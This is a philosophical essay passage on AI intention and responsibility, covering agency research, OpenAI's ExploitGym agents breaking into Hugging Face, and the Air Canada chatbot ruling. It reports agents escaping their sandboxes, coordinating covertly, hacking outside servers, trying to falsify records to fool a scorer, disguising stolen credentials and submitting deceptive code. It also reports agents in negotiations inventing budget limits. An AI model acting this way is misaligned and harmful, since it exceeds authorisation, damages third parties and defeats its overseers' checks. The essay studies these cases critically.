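If Anscombe is right about the cat, a model can fail the test of the inserted word and still be acting intentionally. An older Claude model that can't tell its own words from a researcher's might have intentions as a cat does, in its behavior rather than its reports.

People conclude that a cat wants a bird when they see it creep while the bird is near, freeze when the bird looks up, and change direction when the bird hops. Unlike a cat, a chatbot easily produces sentences like "I meant to say that", but it has little other behaviour that could show an intention. A coding agent that tries one repair after another until the tests pass behaves more like the cat. How such an agent deals with obstacles is probably better evidence of its intentions than anything it says when asked.

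### The feeling of doing something

Psychologists call the feeling of being the one who is doing something the "sense of agency". The most influential explanation is the comparator model, which Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert developed around 2000. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel and look like. If the prediction matches what the senses report, the movement feels like one's own. According to the model, it is hard to tickle oneself because the brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation. In one of their experiments, people moved a lever that made a robot stroke their other hand. The stroking felt more ticklish when the researchers delayed the robot's movement by a fraction of a second.

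Lindsey's suggested mechanism for the inserted word is also a comparator. Some part of the model would check the word in its reply against what its earlier activity had predicted, and injecting "bread" would work by faking that prediction. If so, the comparison doesn't by itself separate the model from people, whose sense of agency may work the same way. Newstead would say that such mechanisms don't explain what interested Anscombe, which is how people know what they are doing under broad descriptions such as "making dinner".

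People can act without a sense of agency. Some people with schizophrenia report that an outside force is moving their hands, even though their hands pick up the pen or comb they need. In Victorian table-turning, people sat with their hands on a table that seemed to move by itself, and Michael Faraday showed with a simple indicator that the sitters were pushing it. By Anscombe's criterion they did not push it intentionally, because they could sincerely say that they weren't aware of doing so.

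The human experiment most like Lindsey's is Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump's 2010 study of skilled typists. Their program secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into correctly typed words. When asked, the typists took the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrections. But their typing slowed after real errors, even corrected ones, and not after inserted ones. Like Llama, the typists seem to have had two ways of keeping track of their own output, and to have based their reports on only one of them. So a model that wrongly accepts a word as its own has made a mistake that competent human agents also make.

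Researchers use intentional binding to study the sense of agency without asking people about it. In a 2002 experiment by Patrick Haggard and colleagues, people pressed a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later than when they pressed the key alone, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when it sounded alone. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed to move apart. Many researchers have since treated binding as a sign that an action is voluntary. But in 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding in people who only watched a virtual hand press a button, so perhaps it reflects a belief that one event caused the other.

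### Libet's clock

Some people think an action must begin with a conscious decision, or volition. In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while they watched a dot move round a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move, which was on average about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a gradual build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, that started about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting it, though he thought the person still had time to cancel it.

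Critics have questioned each step. Alfred Mele argued that the early activity may be a preparation or an urge rather than a decision, since an urge to move doesn't commit anyone to moving. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation of the build-up. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when nothing else settles the moment to move, people may move when the drift crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will then show a gradual rise, because people moved only when activity was high. On this account, the start of the rise doesn't mark a decision by the brain.

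The reported times are doubtful too. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that a tone sounding just after people pressed a button made them report a later time for their intention to press it. Since the tone came after the intention, the reports must partly be inferences from later events. Critics of Lindsey suspect that language models' reports are inferred in the same way.

Newstead points out that even if Libet was right about timing, his result does not address Anscombe's claim. A person may be wrong about when an urge arose and still know that she is taking part in an experiment and flexing her wrist because the experimenter asked her to. She decided to do that when she agreed to take part. Flexing a wrist at an arbitrary moment for no reason is also a strange model for action in general, since most actions have a purpose.

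People usually perform skilled actions without willing each movement separately. A pianist doesn't decide on every note, and David Armstrong described a lorry driver who realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. The driver stopped at red lights and kept to his lane, so it would be odd to say that he did nothing during that time. Habit can also cause mistakes. *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix, 2015) describes slips as errors in performance that violate the agent's own governing intention. For example, a man making tea puts the kettle in the fridge. He guides it neatly on to the shelf, yet he can truthfully say that he didn't know he was putting it there. He was intentionally clearing the worktop but made a mistake in doing so, like a shopper who picks up margarine instead of butter.

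### Does an agent have to be conscious?

These examples show that people don't need to be conscious of every part of an action. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a patient, D.F., who could not say which way a slot was tilted but could turn a card to the right angle and post it through. It doesn't follow that something with no consciousness at all could act. D.F. knew that she was posting a card, and the lorry driver had consciously set out for a destination. Someone who thinks agency requires consciousness can say that the unconscious parts count as action only because they serve a conscious person's purposes.

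People want things under some aspects and not others. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H<sub>2</sub>O. John Searle claimed that facts about behaviour or brain cells can't determine which aspect a person has in mind, and that a state has a definite aspect only if it could at least in principle become conscious. An action is also intentional under some descriptions and not others, so his argument, if sound, would rule out unconscious intentional agents.

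The doubtful step is the claim that only consciousness could settle the aspect. A system could respond differently to "water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O", and draw different conclusions from each. GPT-4 translated the instructions for an explosive when the explosive wasn't named, but refused when the user named it. Searle would answer that the user supplies the aspects and the machine only handles symbols. But then his argument relies on a general view that programs have no meanings of their own, and consciousness adds little to it.

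Zhang and Varshney instead argue from Anscombe that the question "Why?" implies another person who can understand and challenge the reasons. An artist can explain her shading to a friend because both belong to a community in which shading has a point. Following Sebastian Rödl, they hold that acting together requires each person to be conscious of the other's consciousness, which they think an AI system can't be, however well it imitates giving reasons. This argument better supports a conclusion about conversations and joint projects than one about agency in general, since Anscombe credited cats with intentions even though they don't give reasons to anybody. Zhang and Varshney also assume, without argument, that AI systems aren't conscious.

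On the other side, the causal theory does not mention consciousness, and people seem to have desires and beliefs that they aren't conscious of. Davidson's poisoner, for example, could sincerely believe that he acted out of mercy and still have acted on his other motive. Dennett's view doesn't require consciousness either, since an unconscious system could be just as predictable. Libet's results, if they hold up, also support this side. If people act even though their conscious decisions come too late to start the action, then acting can't require a conscious start. Those who conclude from the results that nobody really acts are assuming that acting does require one.

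The dispute partly depends on which kind of consciousness people mean. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and deliberate control. Lindsey says his results could arguably count as evidence of some access consciousness in language models but don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, and he advises against strong conclusions about either. If agency requires only access consciousness, experiments like the inserted word can help show whether a system meets the requirement, because access consciousness concerns how a system uses information. The experiments can't help much if agency requires feeling, because a model that felt nothing could give the same answers.

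Imagine a being that matches an ordinary person in every physical detail but feels nothing. It would write letters, keep promises and return library books, and if asked, it would give the same explanations as the person. If agency requires feeling, as the second requirement says, this being never returned a book, or at least never did so on purpose. Philosophers who find this absurd conclude that feeling isn't necessary for action, though it may be necessary for the action to matter to whoever does it. Others reply that we only call the being's movements "returning a book" because we can't help imagining a person who wants to return it.

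## What did the agents that broke into Hugging Face intend?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August report calls the models' actions "unintended", meaning that nobody at OpenAI intended them. That leaves open whether the agents did. There is much more evidence on this question than in the case of the deleted database, because investigators could read the agents' messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

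### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments and meant to keep them separate from one another. But the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software, and some of them used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet.

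Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.) About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer material they reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test.

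Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, would check the record of what they had done and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. Their attempts to fool this check led to the break-in. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had got the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated one.

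### Clues about the scorer, or the answers?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer had treated those runs. The investigators had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every reason it found. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other runs, 66 as wanting credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

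At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons (97 + 89 − 100), so for most agents the question is which mattered more. The AI system ranked the scorer first for about 60 agents, and solutions or records first for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart because a record of somebody else's run could serve either one.

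OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on solutions, describing agents that wanted to find them in order to cheat. Fortune (2026) had given much the same account in July. The agents did reach solutions, which fits this version, but an agent that wanted to see how the scorer had treated earlier attempts might well have opened the same datasets. In favour of the other version, many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, and the group already knew how to calculate the flags. They thought they still needed a way to make the flag look honestly won.

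An experimenter could separate the two motives with the test that Ward and colleagues used on GPT-4, in which they guaranteed an outcome and checked whether the behaviour changed. Some agents would be told, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Others would be given the solutions that Hugging Face held. If the first group submitted their flags and the second group still attacked Hugging Face, the agents were trying to satisfy the scorer. Nobody has reported such an experiment, and the investigators could not have run it on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

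### Two bombers

Knowing why the agents broke in doesn't tell us which of the results they intended. An agent can bring something about as its end, as a means to its end, as a side effect it foresees, or without foreseeing it at all. Bratman explained the difference between a means and a foreseen side effect with two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to kill children in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a weapons factory, and he knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but Bratman held that only Terror Bomber intends them. He gave three marks of an intended means:

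1. It poses problems to solve. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full.
2. It rules out conflicting plans. He can't also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school.
3. It guides effort. If the children move, he changes his target.

Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve. If the children leave, he bombs the factory anyway.

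The agents' efforts to get into Hugging Face's systems show all three marks. For the first, when Hugging Face rejected the agents' connections because they looked automated, the agents looked for ways around this. When they could read files on a server but not run commands there, hundreds of them worked on running commands. The evidence for the second mark is thinner. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the records it was after, because a rush of other agents might lead someone to fix the weakness. It was setting aside a plan to share the method because that plan conflicted with getting in. For the third mark, Hugging Face's security scanner rejected one agent's file because it contained a stolen password, and the agent then turned to disguising the password.

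The break-in also seems to have been *only* a means, at least for some agents. The agent that had coordinated much of the research into fooling the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They were more like someone who goes through a stranger's drawers in case there is something useful inside, and who intends to search but not to find anything in particular.

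By the same criteria, the agents did not intend to damage Hugging Face as a means to their goal. One agent held a key that it could have used to restart or delete the company's machines. It wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials for other purposes. An agent that intended damage would have used the key. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

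| Result | Best placing | Evidence, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A passing score, for the agent or for others | End | Most of the large shared projects aimed at it, though some agents gave up their own chance to help others |
| Learning how the scorer worked | Means | The reasons labelled for 100 agents, which nobody checked in detail |
| Getting into Hugging Face's systems | Means | All three of Bratman's marks, though the second rests on one agent's reasoning |
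| Going beyond what the task allowed | Foreseen side effect | Agents often wrote that they were doing so |
| An agent's losing its own chance to pass | Foreseen side effect | Agents weighed this loss before risky experiments |
| The work Hugging Face had to do afterwards | Unclear | The published reasoning says almost nothing about it |
| False alarms on the message board | Unforeseen | Agents set them off with their own tests and apologised |
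| The failure of the software service on 4 July | Unknown | Heavy use by agents caused it, but the investigators saw only one agent's record from before 6 July |

The lost chance to pass is perhaps the clearest side effect. Some agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If the experiment failed, they could not get the original back. One agent agreed to go ahead despite this risk, after noting that it had no other way to pass and that the result would help the other agents. It had to work out how to crash the program, but it did not need a plan for losing its chance to pass.

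### A burglar would rather find the door open

The marks are less helpful in deciding whether the agents intended to act without permission. If Hugging Face had made its private datasets public, the agents would have just read them. So someone could say that they intended only to read some files, and that doing so without permission was a side effect, like the noise of the bombs.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot raised it in 1967 with a party of explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the entrance. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. The explorers might claim that they don't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought this was absurd, because the two are too close to separate. Jonathan Bennett later showed how hard it is to say what "too close" means. He pointed out that Terror Bomber needs the children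 only to *seem* dead until the war ends, so by a strict test even he doesn't intend their deaths.

Warren Quinn suggested asking instead whether the plan involves the victims in a way that serves the agent's end. Terror Bomber's plan requires something to happen to the children, while Strategic Bomber's would work just as well if there were no children. We then don't have to decide whether seeming dead is close enough to being dead. Quinn's test fits the break-in fairly well, since the agents' plan used Hugging Face's servers and its users' credentials, but it doesn't settle whether the agents intended the *lack of permission*.

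A burglar who would rather find the door open still intends to force it when it is locked. Similarly, the agents intended to get past Hugging Face's controls, because their plan had to deal with them. The lack of permission is different, because nothing in the plan depended on Hugging Face objecting. To be at fault, the agents only needed to know they lacked permission, not to intend it.

### What the law does with a side effect

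Lawyers, following Jeremy Bentham, distinguish direct from oblique intention. A person directly intends what they aim at, as an end or a means. They obliquely intend a result if they don't aim at it but know that it will come with what they do. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be pleased if the passengers survived, but under English law a jury in a murder case may still find that he intended to kill them. The House of Lords held in *R v Woollin* (1998) that a jury may find this if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result and the defendant realised that it was.

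Criminal law applies to people, so no court could convict the agents, but we can still apply its tests to them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act (1990) makes it an offence to use a computer with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. The person must intend to gain access, but need only know that they lack permission. Wanting to understand a scorer would be no defence, because motive is not part of the offence.

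The agents seem to have known that they weren't authorised to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the program in the task, not on Hugging Face. The investigators' AI system searched between 10 and 30 of the agents' records and often found remarks like this. The investigators report no agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. This counts against Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. METR (2025) had already found in its own tests that earlier models knew their cheating went against what users wanted.

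It is harder to tell whether the agents intended the disruption to Hugging Face. A company whose servers had been broken into was virtually certain to have to investigate and replace its passwords. But the agents obliquely intended this only if they realised it was virtually certain, and the reasoning that the investigators published doesn't show whether they did.

### The chairman and the environment

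Ordinary speakers don't distinguish side effects from aims as sharply as Bratman did. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and the programme goes ahead and does the harm. The second story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment. Among those who read the first story, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

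The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so it can't explain the difference. Across this and a second experiment, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Knobe concluded that moral judgements help determine whether people count a side effect as intentional. Others think that the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's answers. Edouard Machery offered a non-moral explanation. He proposed that people regard a harm as a cost that somebody knowingly incurs for a benefit, and that they think we incur costs intentionally. In his experiment, a man buys a large drink although it now costs a dollar more, and most people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. Far fewer said he intentionally got a souvenir cup that came with the drink and that he didn't care about.

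The agents were in much the same position as the chairman. One of them noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If people judge agents as they judge the chairman, most will say that the agents harmed Hugging Face intentionally. But if the break-in had led to better security at Hugging Face, very few people would say that the agents improved it intentionally, even if an agent had foreseen the improvement and not cared. Bratman could accept both answers, because he thought that we sometimes do a thing intentionally without intending it. So the agents could have harmed Hugging Face intentionally without intending to harm it.

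### Would people say it of a machine?

Several experiments suggest that they would. In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 people a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Many participants were willing to say that the system knew about the risk, and those who did were more willing to blame it. When the story described a more sophisticated system, participants ascribed more knowledge to it and shifted more of the blame to it from the human user.

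In another experiment that year, Stuart and Kneer asked 513 participants about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly ran the same risk. Participants gave similar answers for all three about what they knew and wanted, and about how much they were to blame. The researchers suspected that people were speaking loosely, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start, so they also let participants answer that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense. Most didn't choose that answer. But participants blamed the robot *less* when harm followed than when nothing happened. César Hidalgo and colleagues found a different pattern in a large set of experiments published the same year. People tended to judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results.

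All these studies used short invented stories in which readers were told what the system was aware of, whereas in a real incident people have to work that out for themselves. The studies also show how people use words like "knew", but they aren't evidence of what is going on in the system, since people ascribe desires even to animated shapes. The finding about blame matters more in practice, because if it holds outside the laboratory, every report of how ingenious the agents were will make OpenAI seem a little less responsible for what they did.

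### How far to trust the written reasoning

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, and a model's stated reason may not be the one that produced its behaviour. There are some grounds, however, for taking the reasoning seriously in this case. The agents were keen to falsify the records of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read them, but they showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. One of them wondered whether its thoughts were recorded at all. This suggests that they weren't writing their reasoning to mislead a reader, which makes it better evidence of their motives than the records are.

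The agents' actions also often matched what they wrote. One found it had access to somebody's email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It worried that this would be manipulative, asked the other agents for their consent, received a veto and reasoned that it must not send the message. The investigators' account suggests that it did not. In Anscombe's terms, its answer to "Why?" matched its conduct.

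The weakest part of the investigation is how the records were read. They run to many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When asked again, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. This tendency would make motives look more reasonable than they were, and wanting to understand the scorer sounds more reasonable than wanting to steal the answers. The investigators do not say that this affected their result, but it is a reason to treat the 60 per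 cent figure with caution.

The agents' behaviour alone doesn't settle what they intended. If they were after the scorer, we would expect them to have left Hugging Face once they found nothing about it there, and activity there did fall sharply on 12 July. But a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at about 1:30 that morning, probably because something outside shut them down, so the fall may not mean that they gave up.

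### Whose motive was it?

No agent knew the whole plan. Each read some of the messages and worked on a part, and 25 of the 100 agents in the sample had joined at least partly because another agent gave them a job. So when Wijk and colleagues say what motivated the attack, they are summarising the reasons of many agents. On the simplest view, a group's motive is only a summary of this kind, and the attack was about the scorer because that was the motive of most of the agents that took part. The agents that mainly wanted solutions took part for a different reason, just as some people join a protest to meet their friends.

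Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have aims of their own, which we can't find by counting the members' aims. A company can be committed to a merger that most of its employees oppose. To have such aims, a group needs a procedure for forming and correcting them, such as a vote or a decision by a board of directors. The agents had some of the beginnings of such a procedure. They assigned jobs, reserved shared files and announced plans that others could veto. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and the agents mostly used these conventions to settle who would do what. The investigators describe no procedure by which the agents decided what the attack was for.

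The agents may not have needed a shared intention. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, most of them within a short time. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, had similar tasks, and had the same false belief about the scorer. People caught in the rain will run to the same shelter without agreeing to, because each has enough reason to go there alone. An agent that wrote "I want to see how the scorer works" might have had that motive whether or not any other agent did. An agent that joined only because it had been told to, and never learned what the stolen files were for, intended to get into Hugging Face but did not intend to fool the scorer, even if the files it fetched helped others try.

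## Who acted when Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice?

An agent that fetched files from Hugging Face because another agent told it to was carrying out somebody else's plan, as employees do every day. People usually credit the result of an employee's work to the employer as well. When a clerk at a ticket desk takes a payment, the airline has sold a ticket. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada was similarly responsible for its chatbot.

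### Ninety days to apply

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns advice that the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions at full price and applied within a week. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

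Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline hadn't quite argued that. Taken literally, its argument would also have excused it for anything its human staff told customers.

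Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer reasonable care, it failed to take that care over a misleading statement, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (On the decision's own figures the damages should have been 670.88, because two of its additions are each wrong by ten dollars.)

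The decision carries limited weight. The law academic Steve Hedley, in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so this chatbot may also have been choosing from prewritten answers.

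### Speaking for somebody else

Philosophers call it proxy action when one party's act counts as another's. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains it with the example of a spokesperson. In 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, and Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, read out a denial. Lewis spoke the words, but Obama counted as having denied the charge, and this would have been true even if he had been asleep at the time. If a spokesperson passes on something the principal (the person she speaks for) knows to be false, we accuse the principal of lying.

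Ludwig explains this by comparing a spokesperson with a rook in chess. A piece of wood can serve as a rook only because both players treat it as one, and Ludwig calls this kind of function a status function. A spokesperson has a *status role*, which is a status function that its holder can perform only by exercising her own agency. The principal must authorise her, and the audience must understand the practice and know she is authorised. Lewis could not have spoken for Obama to people who had never heard of spokespersons.

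If Ludwig is right, a chatbot can be a spokesperson only if it is an agent. Cappelen and Dever would say that it is, and Hattiangadi would say that it isn't. But Air Canada's responsibility doesn't depend on which of them is right. A chess rook has its function without doing anything, and the airline and its customers could likewise treat whatever appears in the chat window as the airline's word. Similarly, the owner of a vending machine sells chocolate by stocking the machine and leaving it switched on, and nobody has to ask whether the machine intended a sale.

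Whether a chatbot is a spokesperson or an instrument affects whether a company can disown what it says. A principal can disown what a spokesperson says beyond her authority, since she departed from her instructions. A company that calls its chatbot an instrument can't use this excuse, because a sign or a vending machine has no instructions to exceed. If it calls the chatbot a representative, it can try the excuse, but Ludwig thinks that a principal who knows what was said and stays silent may count as endorsing it. The law also protects outsiders through apparent authority. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes this as the rule that a company has to stand by what someone does if it led people reasonably to believe that person may act for it. So Air Canada would have had difficulty disowning the advice on either description.

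### One promise from four senders

Suppose an airline's customers receive the same false promise, that they can claim the reduced fare after travelling, from four different senders.

| Sender | Who chose the words | Where the mistake may lie |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk | The clerk | The clerk's memory, honesty or training |
| A printed notice | Whoever wrote or approved it | The drafting |
| A scripted web form | A programmer, who also wrote the rule for displaying them | The sentence or the rule |
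| A language model | Nobody | The model, the information the airline gave it, or the testing |

Rivers could treat a fixed page and a chatbot alike because a customer misled by either one reads or hears the same sentence, buys the same ticket and loses the same money.

The differences are on the airline's side. Only the clerk uncontroversially acts, and so could have lied or could give a reason when asked "Why did you say that?" The notice gives everyone the same wrong information, so one correction fixes it. Somebody wrote the promise in the web form, though perhaps nobody foresaw that a customer who ticked a certain pair of boxes would see it. The language model composes its answer when the customer asks, and may give the next customer the right one. The airline can't proofread the answers in advance, but it can test samples, limit the topics, or have the software display the official policy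 instead of a paraphrase. In this respect, the model resembles the clerk, whom the airline also has to train and supervise. But if the model isn't an agent, it resembles the notice in that the airline has no second wrongdoer to blame.

### User, deployer, developer and system

The airline in this example is the deployer, the party that offers a system to the public. Its customer is the user, and the developer may be another company. Since a system's output can be somebody's act in several ways, each attribution needs its own condition:

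- **The user** did it if the output carries out what the user asked for, and the user understood roughly what that was.
- **The deployer** did it if the deployer gave the system a recognised role in its business, and the output falls within what that role appears to cover.
- **The developer** did it if the output results from a choice made in building or training the system, and the developer could have expected outputs of that kind.
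- **The system** did it if producing the output was an action, on whichever account of action one accepts.

More than one condition can hold at once. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reported in May that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in China had ordered two AI companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan, about 14,700 dollars, over mass-produced fake product endorsements. An AI-written summary, OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), describes a tool that wrote the posts from what its users typed in. The users had asked for the posts, so the first condition held. That did not excuse the companies, since writing such posts was the service they sold.

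A developer's training choice is harder to connect with any single sentence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case against the provider of a chatbot, the complaint did not depend on anyone having chosen the chatbot's particular replies. Gervais and Nay describe a system optimised for engagement that its provider released to minors without adequate safeguards. They say this turned design features that might be defensible elsewhere into possible grounds for liability. The company chose the chatbot's general tendency, which is what the third condition concerns.

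The Hangzhou Internet Court dealt with an output that nobody seems to have wanted or foreseen. In 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It invented a campus, insisted that the campus existed, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court reasoned that AI has no standing in Chinese civil law, so the chatbot could not bind itself. The chatbot was also not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and Liang could not reasonably rely on its promise. Sixth Tone, a news site, reported that the court also said the company had not authorised the system to speak for it. The court found no negligence over the invented campus, because the company had displayed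 warnings and used the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy.

Ludwig's condition about the audience explains most of the apparent disagreement between the Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court. Customers reasonably expect an airline's own website to tell them the airline's terms, but there is no comparable practice of treating a general-purpose chatbot's remarks as its developer's commitments. The claimants' losses also differed. Moffatt had paid for flights, while the Chinese court stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm. If an airline's chatbot promised a customer 100,000 dollars, the case would probably resemble Liang's more than Moffatt's, since few people would think the chatbot's role extended that far.

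### Attribution without legal status

Gervais and Nay propose a general approach to such cases and reject two common responses. One is to say that AI systems have no minds, so their behaviour can't have any bearing on legal intent. The other is to make the systems legal persons. Against the first, they point out that the law often doesn't depend on what anyone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed an intention to sell. Companies can also make contracts through automatic systems that no human checks at the time.

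They answer the second by separating three layers. Status concerns who has rights and duties, attribution concerns whose conduct something counts as, and governance concerns insurance, regulation and compensation. A court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without giving the system any status, just as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. The system is then a "phantom agent", which has effects in the law but bears no responsibility there. Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat its conduct as intentional:

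1. **Autonomy and initiative:** whether it chooses means or starts things without human direction at the time.
2. **Goal persistence:** whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective.
3. **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers made it likely that people would trust it or become attached to it.
4. **Opacity:** whether anyone can reconstruct why it did what it did.
5. **Deployment context:** whether it works in a high-risk field such as health care, or with vulnerable people.

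For the first two, they offer experiments. In 50 trials with one setback after another, no agent drifted from its goal, although some gave up pursuing it. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. A company that sends such an agent to negotiate can't easily claim to be surprised when it bluffs. However, Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering, so the results need independent checking.

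One of the factors, persistence, is evidence of purpose, as when a coding agent tries one repair after another. Another, opacity, matters because the company controls the system and the victim doesn't, so a court that demanded proof of a human intention might never get it. Opacity isn't evidence of purpose, since being harder to understand doesn't make a system more purposeful. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors don't show that a system *really* intends anything, and they think the same system could count as acting intentionally in a negligence claim but not in a criminal trial.

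Courts may not need to call the system's conduct intentional. Air Canada's chatbot answered one question and, as far as the decision shows, pursued no goal. Rivers never asked whether it had intentions, and the airline still lost. Gervais and Nay point out that the law holds keepers liable for what their dangerous animals do without ascribing intent to the animals. They reply that attributing intent to a system stops companies from using its autonomy as an excuse, but a rule that companies are liable for their systems would do this too. Calling the conduct intentional probably helps most where the law requires a purpose, as in fraud, because there a court has to decide whether an invented budget limit was a lie and whose lie it was.

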